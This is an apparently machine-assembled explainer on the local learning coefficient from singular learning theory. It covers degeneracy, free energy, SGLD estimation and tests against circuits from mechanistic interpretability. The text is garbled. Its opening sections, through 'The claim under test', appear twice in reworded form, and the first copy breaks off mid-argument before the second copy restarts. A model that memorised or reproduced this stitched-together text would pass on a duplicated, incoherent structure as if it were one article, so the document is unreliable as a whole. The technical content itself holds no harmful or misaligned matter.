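# Testing learning-coefficient measurements against circuits known from reverse engineering

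## Degeneracy, the learning coefficient and known circuits

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss near one setting of its parameters. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed since about 2000. Some AI researchers now estimate the LLC throughout training, because they think a change in it means the network is building or rebuilding an internal mechanism. They can test this only in the few networks, most of them small, whose mechanisms researchers have worked out by other means.

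### Parameters, loss and free directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The adjustable numbers in that series are its parameters, or weights. A toy network may have a few dozen, and a large language model has billions. The loss measures how badly the network does. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece of text that came next. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step takes a small batch of examples, finds the small change to the parameters that lowers the loss on that batch fastest, and applies it.

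The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. With two parameters, it is a surface whose height at each point is the loss for those parameter values. The training loss is an average over the training examples. The LLC is a property of the population loss, which is the average over the whole distribution those examples came from.

Classical statistics assumes that the loss rises like a parabola in every direction from its minimum. This assumption fails for neural networks. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling all the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out doesn't change what the network computes. Degeneracy means that in some directions the loss stays constant, as it does here, or rises more slowly than a parabola.

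The ReLU rescaling exists in almost every network of that design, so we can infer little from it about what a particular network has learned. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the LLC, called such symmetries boring in his conversation with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Other free directions depend on the solution. Levine (2026) gives a simple example in *Math for AI safety*. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values, because the next layer multiplies the result by zero. These weights are therefore free only if the network doesn't use that unit.

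### Degeneracy as a rate of shrinking volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned Watanabe's global quantity into a local one, which applies to a single solution. Start at a local minimum of the population loss and draw a small ball around it, small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. Pick a margin ε. Collect every parameter setting in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε, and call the volume of that set V(ε). Now let ε go to zero. The volume shrinks according to a law that Watanabe found:

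V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and the constant c is positive. The multiplicity m is a whole number, often 1, that adds a slowly varying correction. A lower λ means more degeneracy, because the volume shrinks more slowly as the margin tightens, and many nearby settings still do almost as well at a strict margin.

If a model has one parameter x and its loss is x², the settings with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 shrinks the first interval to a quarter of its length and the second to half. A parameter with no effect on the loss keeps its full range however small ε is, so it contributes 0 to λ.

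When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their contributions to λ add up. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, for which λ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions gives d/2, the largest possible value, which is why people often describe the LLC as half an effective number of parameters.

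The effective number of parameters can be lower than the actual number even when every parameter affects the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate this with the loss (u + v)². At a minimum, changing u or v alone raises the loss, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The settings with loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0, whose width and area are both proportional to √ε. λ is therefore 1/2 even though there are two parameters, because the data constrain only their sum.

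The logarithm in the law appears when free directions cross. Levine's example is a²b², which is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect settings form a cross. From the centre, one can move along either arm without raising the loss, but not along both at once. The area near the cross is of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Three properties of the definition matter for any test. The first is that the LLC does not measure curvature. Replacing x² with 100x² makes the bowl much steeper, but the interval's length is still proportional to ε^(1/2), and only the constant c changes. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a broad or narrow basin. More generally, Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters the LLC, so it does not depend on how one writes the network down.

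The LLC also measures complexity relative to an architecture, which need not match what a person would call simple. Lau and colleagues illustrated this with a one-parameter model that mixes two functions, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ copies its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the best setting is w = 1 and the LLC there is 1/2. If they come from the lookup table, the best setting is w = 0, the squared error grows only as w¹⁶, and the LLC is 1/16. By this measure the random table is less complex, because the model stays close to it over a wide range of w. Lau and colleagues grant that the example feels contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. Still, a fall in the LLC does not by itself mean that a network has found an algorithm that a person would call simpler.

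Finally, the definition requires a local minimum, and a half-trained network is usually not at one. At a saddle point, where some directions lead downhill, the volume of settings below the margin does not shrink to zero and, as Levine notes, the coefficient has not yet been defined. In practice, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling nearby parameters, and they apply the same procedure to half-trained networks.

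### The trade-off between fit and complexity

The LLC earned its place in statistics through a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts with a prior probability for every setting, multiplies each by the probability that the setting assigned to the observed data, and rescales so that the total is one. The outcome is the posterior. To find out how much of it lies near a given minimum, one computes the local free energy of that neighbourhood,

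F = −log ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw,

where n is the number of examples, L(w) the average loss on them, φ the prior, and the integral runs over the neighbourhood. Low free energy means a large share of the posterior. Watanabe's formula approximates it for large n:

F ≈ n L + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the minimum. The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and includes a bounded remainder.

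The second term follows, roughly, from the volume law. If a setting's loss exceeds the minimum by δ, its posterior weight falls by a factor of exp(−nδ), so only settings with loss within about 1/n of the minimum keep much weight. Their volume is V(1/n), or about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume gives the λ log n term and the log log n correction, so solutions with less low-loss volume around them have a larger penalty.

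Free energy weights loss by n and the LLC by log n, so fit matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate. Suppose there are two minima, and the second has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the second minimum's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 relative to the first, but its extra complexity adds about 69, so the posterior sits almost entirely at the first. With 100,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 1,000 and the complexity adds about 115, so the posterior strongly favors the second. Leaving out the lower-order terms, the two minima have equal free energy at about 9,100 examples. Between 500 examples before that point and 500 after it, the odds shift from more than 80 to 1 for the first minimum to more than 80 to 1 for the second.

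Given the formula, we should therefore expect Bayesian learning to move in jumps from rough solutions with a low LLC to more accurate ones with a higher LLC. A second result relates the coefficient to generalisation. When the model can represent the true source of the data exactly, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is λ/n to leading order. Both results require technical conditions, including that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters. Another condition concerns the variance of the loss, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for experiments with real data.

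### Gradient descent is a different process

Nobody trains large networks this way. Training moves a single parameter setting through the loss landscape of a fixed dataset as the number of steps increases. The free energy formula describes a probability distribution over all parameter settings as the number of examples grows, and it doesn't include training steps.

If Bayesian learning passes through qualitatively different solutions, one might guess that gradient descent does something similar. Murfet told Filan that no rigorous theory justifies this inference and that one has to check whether it holds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its connection to stages in ordinary training as conjectural.

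Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, remarks that there is little prior reason to expect gradient methods to reach degenerate solutions, then identifies a mechanism that could push them there. He studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate, after it has reached the lowest possible loss. A two-parameter version of his example has the loss x⁴y². The loss is zero everywhere on both axes, but it rises as y² moving off the x-axis and as x⁴ moving off the y-axis, so the y-axis is more degenerate. In his heuristic calculation, a particle that starts on the x-axis drifts towards the origin, reaches the y-axis and never leaves it.

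Singular learning theorists would hope for this behaviour, and it follows from the dynamics without a Bayesian argument. But the result is still some way from describing real training. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to the limit he describes, his method does not cover the lopsided noise of real minibatches, and he leaves open how to connect a fixed dataset with a theory about growing ones. For now, the evidence that the LLC is informative about trained networks has to come from experiments.

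### What a circuit is and how researchers establish one

The experiments compare the LLC with findings from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers in this field usually explain networks in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the components are mostly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position separately.

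A language model must represent the subject as plural to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" instead of "is". Researchers have three main tools for finding where the model does this.

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, fitted to predict a quantity from a network's internal values, called activations. If a probe can tell plural subjects from singular ones in sentences it has not seen, the activations it reads contain that information, but the network may not use it to make its prediction. Both Levine and Ji et al. insist that showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention.

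Ablation is the simplest intervention. It means replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Activation patching is more precise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as three runs of the network. The first run takes "The keys on the table" as input. The second takes "The key on the table", and its activations are stored. The third repeats the first, but with one component's activation replaced by the stored value from the second. If the prediction shifts from "are" towards "is", that component passes on whether the subject is singular or plural.

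Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give two tests for whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit gets its activations from a different, corrupted input. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly. By their account, a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

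Other problems come from the tools. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for this kind of work, reports several checks side by side because the results depend on what replaces the removed components. A different replacement can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. When two heads do the same job, removing either one may show almost no effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions that patching studies tend to leave unstated, such as that the patch does not activate a previously dormant parallel circuit.

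The description of a known circuit can thus contain errors, but it is still a useful reference because those errors have different causes from errors in the LLC. Researchers establish a circuit by choosing inputs, altering activations and recording predictions, without measuring volumes or sampling nearby parameters. If both kinds of evidence point to the same training step or attention head, a shared mistake is unlikely to explain the agreement. The reference is much more reliable in the smallest networks, where researchers can sometimes write down the whole algorithm and compare it with the weights.

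### The claim under test

Hoogland and colleagues claim, based on two small transformers, that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in internal computation. They divided each training run into stages at the plateaus of the estimated LLC, then looked for what had changed in the network during each stage. They identified a change in most stages.

The word "drives" in their title implies a causal connection, but they leave the search for one to future work, so the evidence can bear only on the claim of coincidence. They also expect only large changes, such as a whole new ability, to show in the LLC of an entire network, so a small change that leaves the curve flat would not refute them.

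They also don't commit to whether the LLC should rise or fall in a transition. In the textbook Bayesian transition, the LLC rises as the loss falls, yet in both networks they found stages in which the LLC fell. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so the formula allows it, but they call a full theoretical account an open problem. This weakens the claim somewhat, since a rise and a fall can both count as support for it.

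One reason to expect changes in the learning coefficient to coincide with the formation of circuits is the Bayesian picture of jumps between solutions, subject to the reservations about gradient descent already given. Hoogland and colleagues also draw on the theory of nonlinear dynamical systems, in which degeneracy in a potential can produce development in stages. Biologists have applied this idea to how cells become specialized.

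The argument I find hardest to dismiss is more direct than either of these, and it needs no theory of learning.

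## Degeneracy, the learning coefficient and known circuits

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss near one setting of its parameters. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed since about 2000. Some AI researchers now estimate the LLC repeatedly while a network trains, because they think a change in it means the network is building or rebuilding some internal mechanism. They can check this only in the few networks, most of them small, whose mechanisms researchers have worked out by other means.

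### Parameters, loss and free directions

A neural network turns an input into an output by a series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The adjustable numbers in that series are its parameters, or weights. A toy network may have a few dozen, and a large language model has billions. The loss measures how badly the network does. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece of text that came next. Networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters lowers the loss on that batch fastest, and applies it.

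The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. With two parameters, it can be pictured as a terrain, where position represents the parameters and height represents the loss. The training loss averages over the training examples, while the population loss averages over the whole distribution they were drawn from. The LLC is a property of the population loss.

Classical statistics assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl around its lowest point, rising like a parabola in every direction. Neural networks break this assumption. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling all the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's output unchanged. Degeneracy is the presence of directions along which the loss stays constant, as in this example, or rises more slowly than a parabola.

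The ReLU rescaling exists in practically every network of that design, so it carries little information about what a particular network has learned. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the LLC, called such symmetries boring when he spoke to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Other free directions depend on the solution, and Levine (2026) gives a simple case in *Math for AI safety*. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values, because the next layer multiplies the result by zero. The weights into a unit can therefore take any values only if the network doesn't use that unit.

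### Degeneracy as a rate of shrinking volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned Watanabe's global quantity into a local one, which applies to a single solution. Start at a local minimum of the population loss and draw a small ball around it, small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. Pick a margin ε. Collect every parameter setting in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε, and call the volume of that set V(ε). Now let ε go to zero. The volume shrinks according to a law that Watanabe found:

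V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c is positive, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a slowly varying correction when it is larger than 1. A lower λ means more degeneracy, because the volume shrinks more slowly and many nearby settings do almost as well even at a strict margin.

If a model has one parameter x and its loss is x², the values of x with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, which is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 shrinks the first interval to a quarter of its length and the second to half. A parameter with no effect on the loss keeps its full range however small ε is, so it contributes 0 to λ.

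When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their contributions to λ add. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, for which λ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, the largest value possible, which is why people often describe the LLC as half an effective number of parameters.

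The effective number of parameters can be lower than the actual number even when every parameter matters. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate this with the loss (u + v)². Starting from a minimum, changing u or v alone raises the loss, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The settings with loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0, whose width and area are proportional to √ε. Although there are two parameters, λ = 1/2 because the data constrain only their sum.

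The logarithm in the law appears when directions of constant loss cross. Levine's example is the loss a²b², which is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so its minima form a cross. At the centre, changing either a or b alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The area near the cross where the loss is below ε is of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The LLC does not measure curvature. Replacing x² with 100x² makes the bowl much steeper, but the interval is still proportional to ε^(1/2), and only the constant c changes. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a broad or narrow basin. More generally, Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, invertible changes of variables leave the LLC unchanged, so it does not depend on the coordinates used for the network's parameters.

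The LLC measures complexity relative to an architecture, which need not match what a person would call simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter w and mixes two functions, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ copies its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the best setting is w = 1 and the LLC there is 1/2. If they come from the lookup table, the best setting is w = 0, where the squared error grows only as w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. The random table is less complex by this measure because the model stays close to it over a wide range of w. Lau and colleagues grant that the example feels contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. Still, a fall in the LLC does not by itself mean that a network has found an algorithm a person would call simpler.

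The definition needs a local minimum, and a network halfway through training is usually not at one. At a saddle point, some directions lead downhill, so the volume of settings below the margin does not shrink to zero. Levine notes that finding the right definition is still part of the problem. In practice, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling nearby parameters, and they apply the same procedure to half-trained networks.

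### The trade-off between fit and complexity

The LLC matters in statistics because of a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts with a prior probability for every setting, multiplies each by the probability that the setting assigned to the observed data, and rescales so that the total is one. The outcome is the posterior. To find out how much of it lies near a given minimum, one computes the local free energy of that neighbourhood,

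F = −log ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw,

where n is the number of examples, L(w) the average loss on them, φ the prior, and the integral runs over the neighbourhood. Low free energy means a large share of the posterior. Watanabe's formula approximates it for large n:

F ≈ n L + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the minimum. The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and has a bounded remainder.

The second term follows, roughly, from the volume law. The posterior weight of a setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by δ is multiplied by exp(−nδ), so only settings within about 1/n of the minimum keep much weight. Their volume is V(1/n), or about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n, along with the log log n correction. The penalty is larger for solutions whose surrounding volume shrinks faster as n grows.

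In the free energy, the loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples n and the complexity term in proportion to log n, so the balance between them shifts as data accumulate. Suppose there are two minima, and the second has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss reduces the second minimum's free energy by 10 but the higher LLC raises it by about 69, so the posterior is almost entirely at the first. With 100,000 examples, the reduction is 1,000 and the increase is about 115, so nearly all the posterior is at the second. Ignoring lower-order terms, the two have equal free energy at about 9,100 examples. The posterior shifts quickly around that point, and the odds go from more than 80 to 1 for the first minimum 500 examples before it to more than 80 to 1 for the second 500 examples after it.

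Given the formula, we should therefore expect Bayesian learning to jump from rough solutions with a low LLC to more accurate ones with a higher LLC. A second result relates the coefficient to generalisation. When the model can represent the true source of the data exactly, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is λ/n to leading order. Both results require technical conditions, including that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters. Another condition concerns the variance of the loss, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for experiments with real data.

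### Gradient descent is a different process

Nobody trains large networks this way. A network in training is a single point that moves through the loss landscape of a fixed dataset as the number of steps increases. The free energy formula describes a probability distribution over all parameter settings as the number of examples grows, and it has no term for training steps.

Murfet told Filan that no rigorous theory shows that gradient descent passes through qualitatively different solutions when Bayesian learning does. He said that one might guess it does something similar, but has to check empirically. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) counts the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but still calls its relation to stages in ordinary training conjectural.

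Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, remarks that there is little prior reason for gradient methods to end up at degenerate solutions, then identifies a mechanism that could push them there. The paper studies gradient descent after it has reached the lowest possible loss, with equal random noise in every direction and in the limit of a small learning rate. A simple version of Larsson's two-parameter example has the loss x⁴y². The loss is zero everywhere on both axes, but it rises as y² away from the x-axis and as x⁴ away from the y-axis, so the y-axis is more degenerate. In Larsson's heuristic calculation, a particle that starts on the x-axis drifts until it hits the y-axis and then never leaves that axis.

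That is the behaviour singular learning theorists would hope for, and it follows from the dynamics without a Bayesian argument. But the setting does not fully match real training. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to that limit, the method does not yet extend to more general kinds of noise, and it is still unclear how a theory about growing datasets applies to a fixed one. For now, the evidence that the LLC is informative about trained networks has to come from experiments.

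### What a circuit is and how researchers establish one

The experiments compare the LLC with findings from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They usually explain a network in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of the network's components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the components are mostly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position separately.

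Suppose someone wants to know how a language model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is". The network must represent somewhere that the subject is plural, and researchers can look for that representation in several ways.

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher fits to predict a quantity from a network's internal values, called activations. If a probe can tell plural subjects from singular ones in sentences outside its training data, those activations contain the information, but the network may not use it to make its prediction. Both Levine and Ji et al. insist that showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

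The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs to measure how much worse the network does.

Activation patching is more precise, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) breaks it down into three runs of the network. The first run uses "The keys on the table". The second uses "The key on the table" and stores the activations. The third uses the plural phrase again, but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the singular phrase. If the prediction shifts from "are" towards "is", that component passes on whether the subject is singular or plural.

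In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two tests for whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit gets its activations from a different, corrupted input. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly. By their account, a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

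Other problems come from the tools. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit analysis, reports several checks because the result depends on what replaces the removed components. A different replacement can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. When two heads do the same job, removing either one may have almost no visible effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions behind patching, such as that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

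A known circuit can therefore contain errors, but it is still a useful reference because those errors have different sources from errors in the LLC. Researchers establish a circuit by choosing inputs, altering activations and recording predictions, without measuring volumes or sampling nearby parameters. If both kinds of evidence point to the same training step or attention head, a shared mistake is an unlikely explanation. Circuits are much more reliable references in the smallest networks, where researchers can sometimes write down the whole algorithm and compare it with the weights.

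### The claim under test

Hoogland and colleagues claim, based on two small transformers, that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in internal computation. They divided each training run into stages at the plateaus of the estimated LLC, then looked for what had changed in the network during each stage. They identified a change in most stages.

The word "drives" in their title implies a causal connection, but they leave the search for one to future work, so the evidence can bear only on the claim that the changes coincide. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of a whole new ability, to show in the LLC of an entire network, so a small change that leaves the curve flat would not refute that claim.

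They also don't commit to whether the LLC should rise or fall. In the standard Bayesian transition, the LLC rises as the loss falls, but in both networks they found stages in which the LLC fell. The free energy formula allows this, since a fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they call a full theoretical account an open problem. This weakens the claim somewhat, because both a rise and a fall can count as support for it.

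One reason to expect changes in the learning coefficient to coincide with changes in a model's circuits is the Bayesian picture of jumps between solutions, though it is unclear how far that picture applies to gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues also appeal to the theory of nonlinear dynamical systems, in which degeneracy in a potential can produce development in stages. Biologists have observed this connection in living systems too.

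A more direct argument, which needs no theory of learning, is that a component's weights can vary less freely once it starts to do useful work. Ji and colleagues reason that the more of a computation a component carries, the more its removal should matter and the faster shifting its parameters should raise the loss. Shifting a component's parameters changes its output, and patching only that changed output into the original network gives exactly the same prediction. Every change to a component's weights is therefore also an intervention on its activations, so geometry and mechanism must be related to some degree. The relation could still be too loose to be useful, because the LLC of a whole network covers all directions in its parameter space, and a new circuit might constrain some weights while others become less constrained.

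The LLC matters because researchers can estimate it without knowing any of a network's circuits. If the claim holds, a sudden change in the LLC would be a sign that something inside the network is worth examining. This matters for safety, according to Levine, because two networks can fit the same training data by different mechanisms and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Testing them on held-out data from the same source will not reveal the difference.

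A small, understood network is the easiest case for the claim. The argument from constrained weights doesn't depend on size, so it ought to work there if it works anywhere. Researchers can train such a network many times, estimate the LLC carefully, and identify when the circuit formed. If the circuit forms and the LLC does not respond, or if the LLC shifts sharply while the computation stays the same, a defender can blame the estimate or the account of the circuit, or say that the change was too small to register. Other researchers can check each of these explanations in a small network, but mostly cannot in a large language model. If the LLC missed a known mechanism in a small network, it would therefore be poor evidence for an unknown one in a large model. Success in small networks is harder to extend to large models. Murfet told Filan that it was still unclear whether stages of this kind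 matter in very large models at all.

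## Estimating the coefficient and checking the estimator

The only known way to calculate an LLC exactly uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is impractical for almost any real network. Researchers therefore estimate the LLC, usually with a sampling procedure that Lau and colleagues developed.

### The sampling procedure

The free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, suggests estimating λ by subtracting nL from F and dividing by log n. Computing F directly requires an integral over all the network's parameters, but Watanabe showed in 2013 that an average can replace it. Multiplying the loss in the posterior by an inverse temperature β = 1/log n flattens the distribution, and the average of nL under this flatter distribution agrees with F to leading order.

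Lau and colleagues confined the average to the surroundings of one checkpoint w* by adding a penalty for moving away from it. This gives a probability distribution over parameter settings w,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss on n examples. They draw from this localized, tempered posterior with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeats the step

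w ← w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise.

The gradient ∇L comes from a small random batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in each coordinate. Without the noise, this would be gradient descent with a spring pulling the parameters back to w*. Once the loss has levelled off, one averages it over the remaining steps and computes

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

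The volume law explains the factor nβ. If we ignore the spring and assume that the volume of settings with excess loss below x is exactly proportional to x^λ, then the density of volume at excess loss x is proportional to x^(λ−1). The sampling distribution weights this density by exp(−nβx). The mean excess loss is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

This argument treats the neighbourhood as having a sharp edge, but the spring only makes distant draws less likely. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the two versions have the same coefficient for suitable γ.

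### What the settings do

The sample size n and the inverse temperature β affect the sampling distribution mainly through their product, which sets how much extra loss the draws have. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000. Around a solution with an LLC of 1,000, the draws then have a loss about 0.014 above the checkpoint's. A larger product keeps the draws closer to the minimum loss, where the volume law is more accurate, but it also magnifies errors. At nβ = 72,000, an error of 0.001 in the loss at w* would shift the estimate by 72.

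The localization strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled back toward its starting point. If γ is too small, the sampler can move to a different solution. Ji and colleagues found that in a billion-parameter model, the usual settings let the draws move far enough to change the model's predictions. If γ is too large, the pull outweighs the gradient and the draws hardly depend on the loss. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for their calibration tests and γ = 100 for a small transformer.

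They consider the step size ε the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler stops before it has spread out fully, and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable, so the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. To detect this, they borrow a formula from a related sampler that rejects steps with large numerical errors, and aim for an acceptance probability between 0.90 and 0.95. Their appendix recommends larger steps when the probability is below that range, but this must be a slip, since low acceptance is a sign that the steps are already too large.

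The chain must be long enough for the loss to stop rising, and even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient. Lau and colleagues ran 10,000 to 50,000 steps in their calibration tests and discarded the first 90 per cent. Larger networks needed smaller steps and therefore longer chains.

### The estimate on a quadratic loss

For a loss that is exactly quadratic, Ji and colleagues give a formula for what perfect sampling would return. Write τ for nβ and r for 1/√γ, which is the typical distance a parameter would move if only the spring restrained it. If the loss has curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on along its principal directions, the estimate is

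½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

Each term comes from a single direction u with loss ½μu². The draws of u are Gaussian with variance 1/(τμ + 1/r²), so their average loss is ½μ/(τμ + 1/r²). Multiplying this by τ gives the term.

Suppose there are three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and r = 1. All three are quadratic, so the true LLC is 1.5. The table gives each direction's contribution to the estimate.

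| τ | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.4995 | 0.455 | 1.45 |
| limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When τ is very small, the estimate is close to ½τr² times the total curvature, and nearly all of it comes from the steepest direction. When τ is very large, the estimate approaches half the number of directions in which the loss rises at all. For intermediate τ, a direction adds about ½ to the estimate if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²), and almost nothing if its curvature is well below. This threshold equals γ/(nβ), so multiplying the spring stiffness γ by ten has the same effect as dividing nβ by ten.

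An LLC estimate at finite settings can depend on the coordinates used for the parameters, although the true LLC does not. Measuring a parameter in units ten times larger multiplies its curvature by 100, which may move the curvature across the threshold. Lau and colleagues rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant. However, they had adjusted the sampler by hand for each rescaling, which is not possible when the relevant scales are unknown.

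### Networks with known coefficients

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tested the sampler on the losses u² and u²v², which both have an LLC of 1/2. With τ = 10,000 and the minimum loss known exactly, the estimates were 0.53 and 0.40. The estimate for u² is slightly high because finite steps spread the draws too widely, and a direct calculation for this step size gives 0.526. For u²v², whose minima form a cross, even perfect sampling would return only 0.43, because the logarithmic correction in the volume law shrinks very slowly as τ grows. When Cai replaced the true minimum with the lowest noisy loss along the chain, both estimates jumped to about 11, because an error of roughly 0.001 in the reference loss, multiplied by 10,000, adds roughly 10 to the estimate.

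Deep linear networks provide a larger test. They multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps, so they can compute only what a single matrix could. Their loss is still highly degenerate, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest LLC among the perfect solutions of such a network. Lau and colleagues compared its values with estimates from 545 random networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and found close agreement at every size. The two also agreed when they first trained the network and estimated the LLC at the solution training found. Some other runs failed because the sampling chains diverged.

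*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the reference value in that test was not quite right. A randomly chosen perfect solution may have a higher LLC than the lowest among all perfect solutions, so Aoyagi's formula gave only a lower bound. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed solutions whose LLCs they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate solutions possible, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is so demanding for them.

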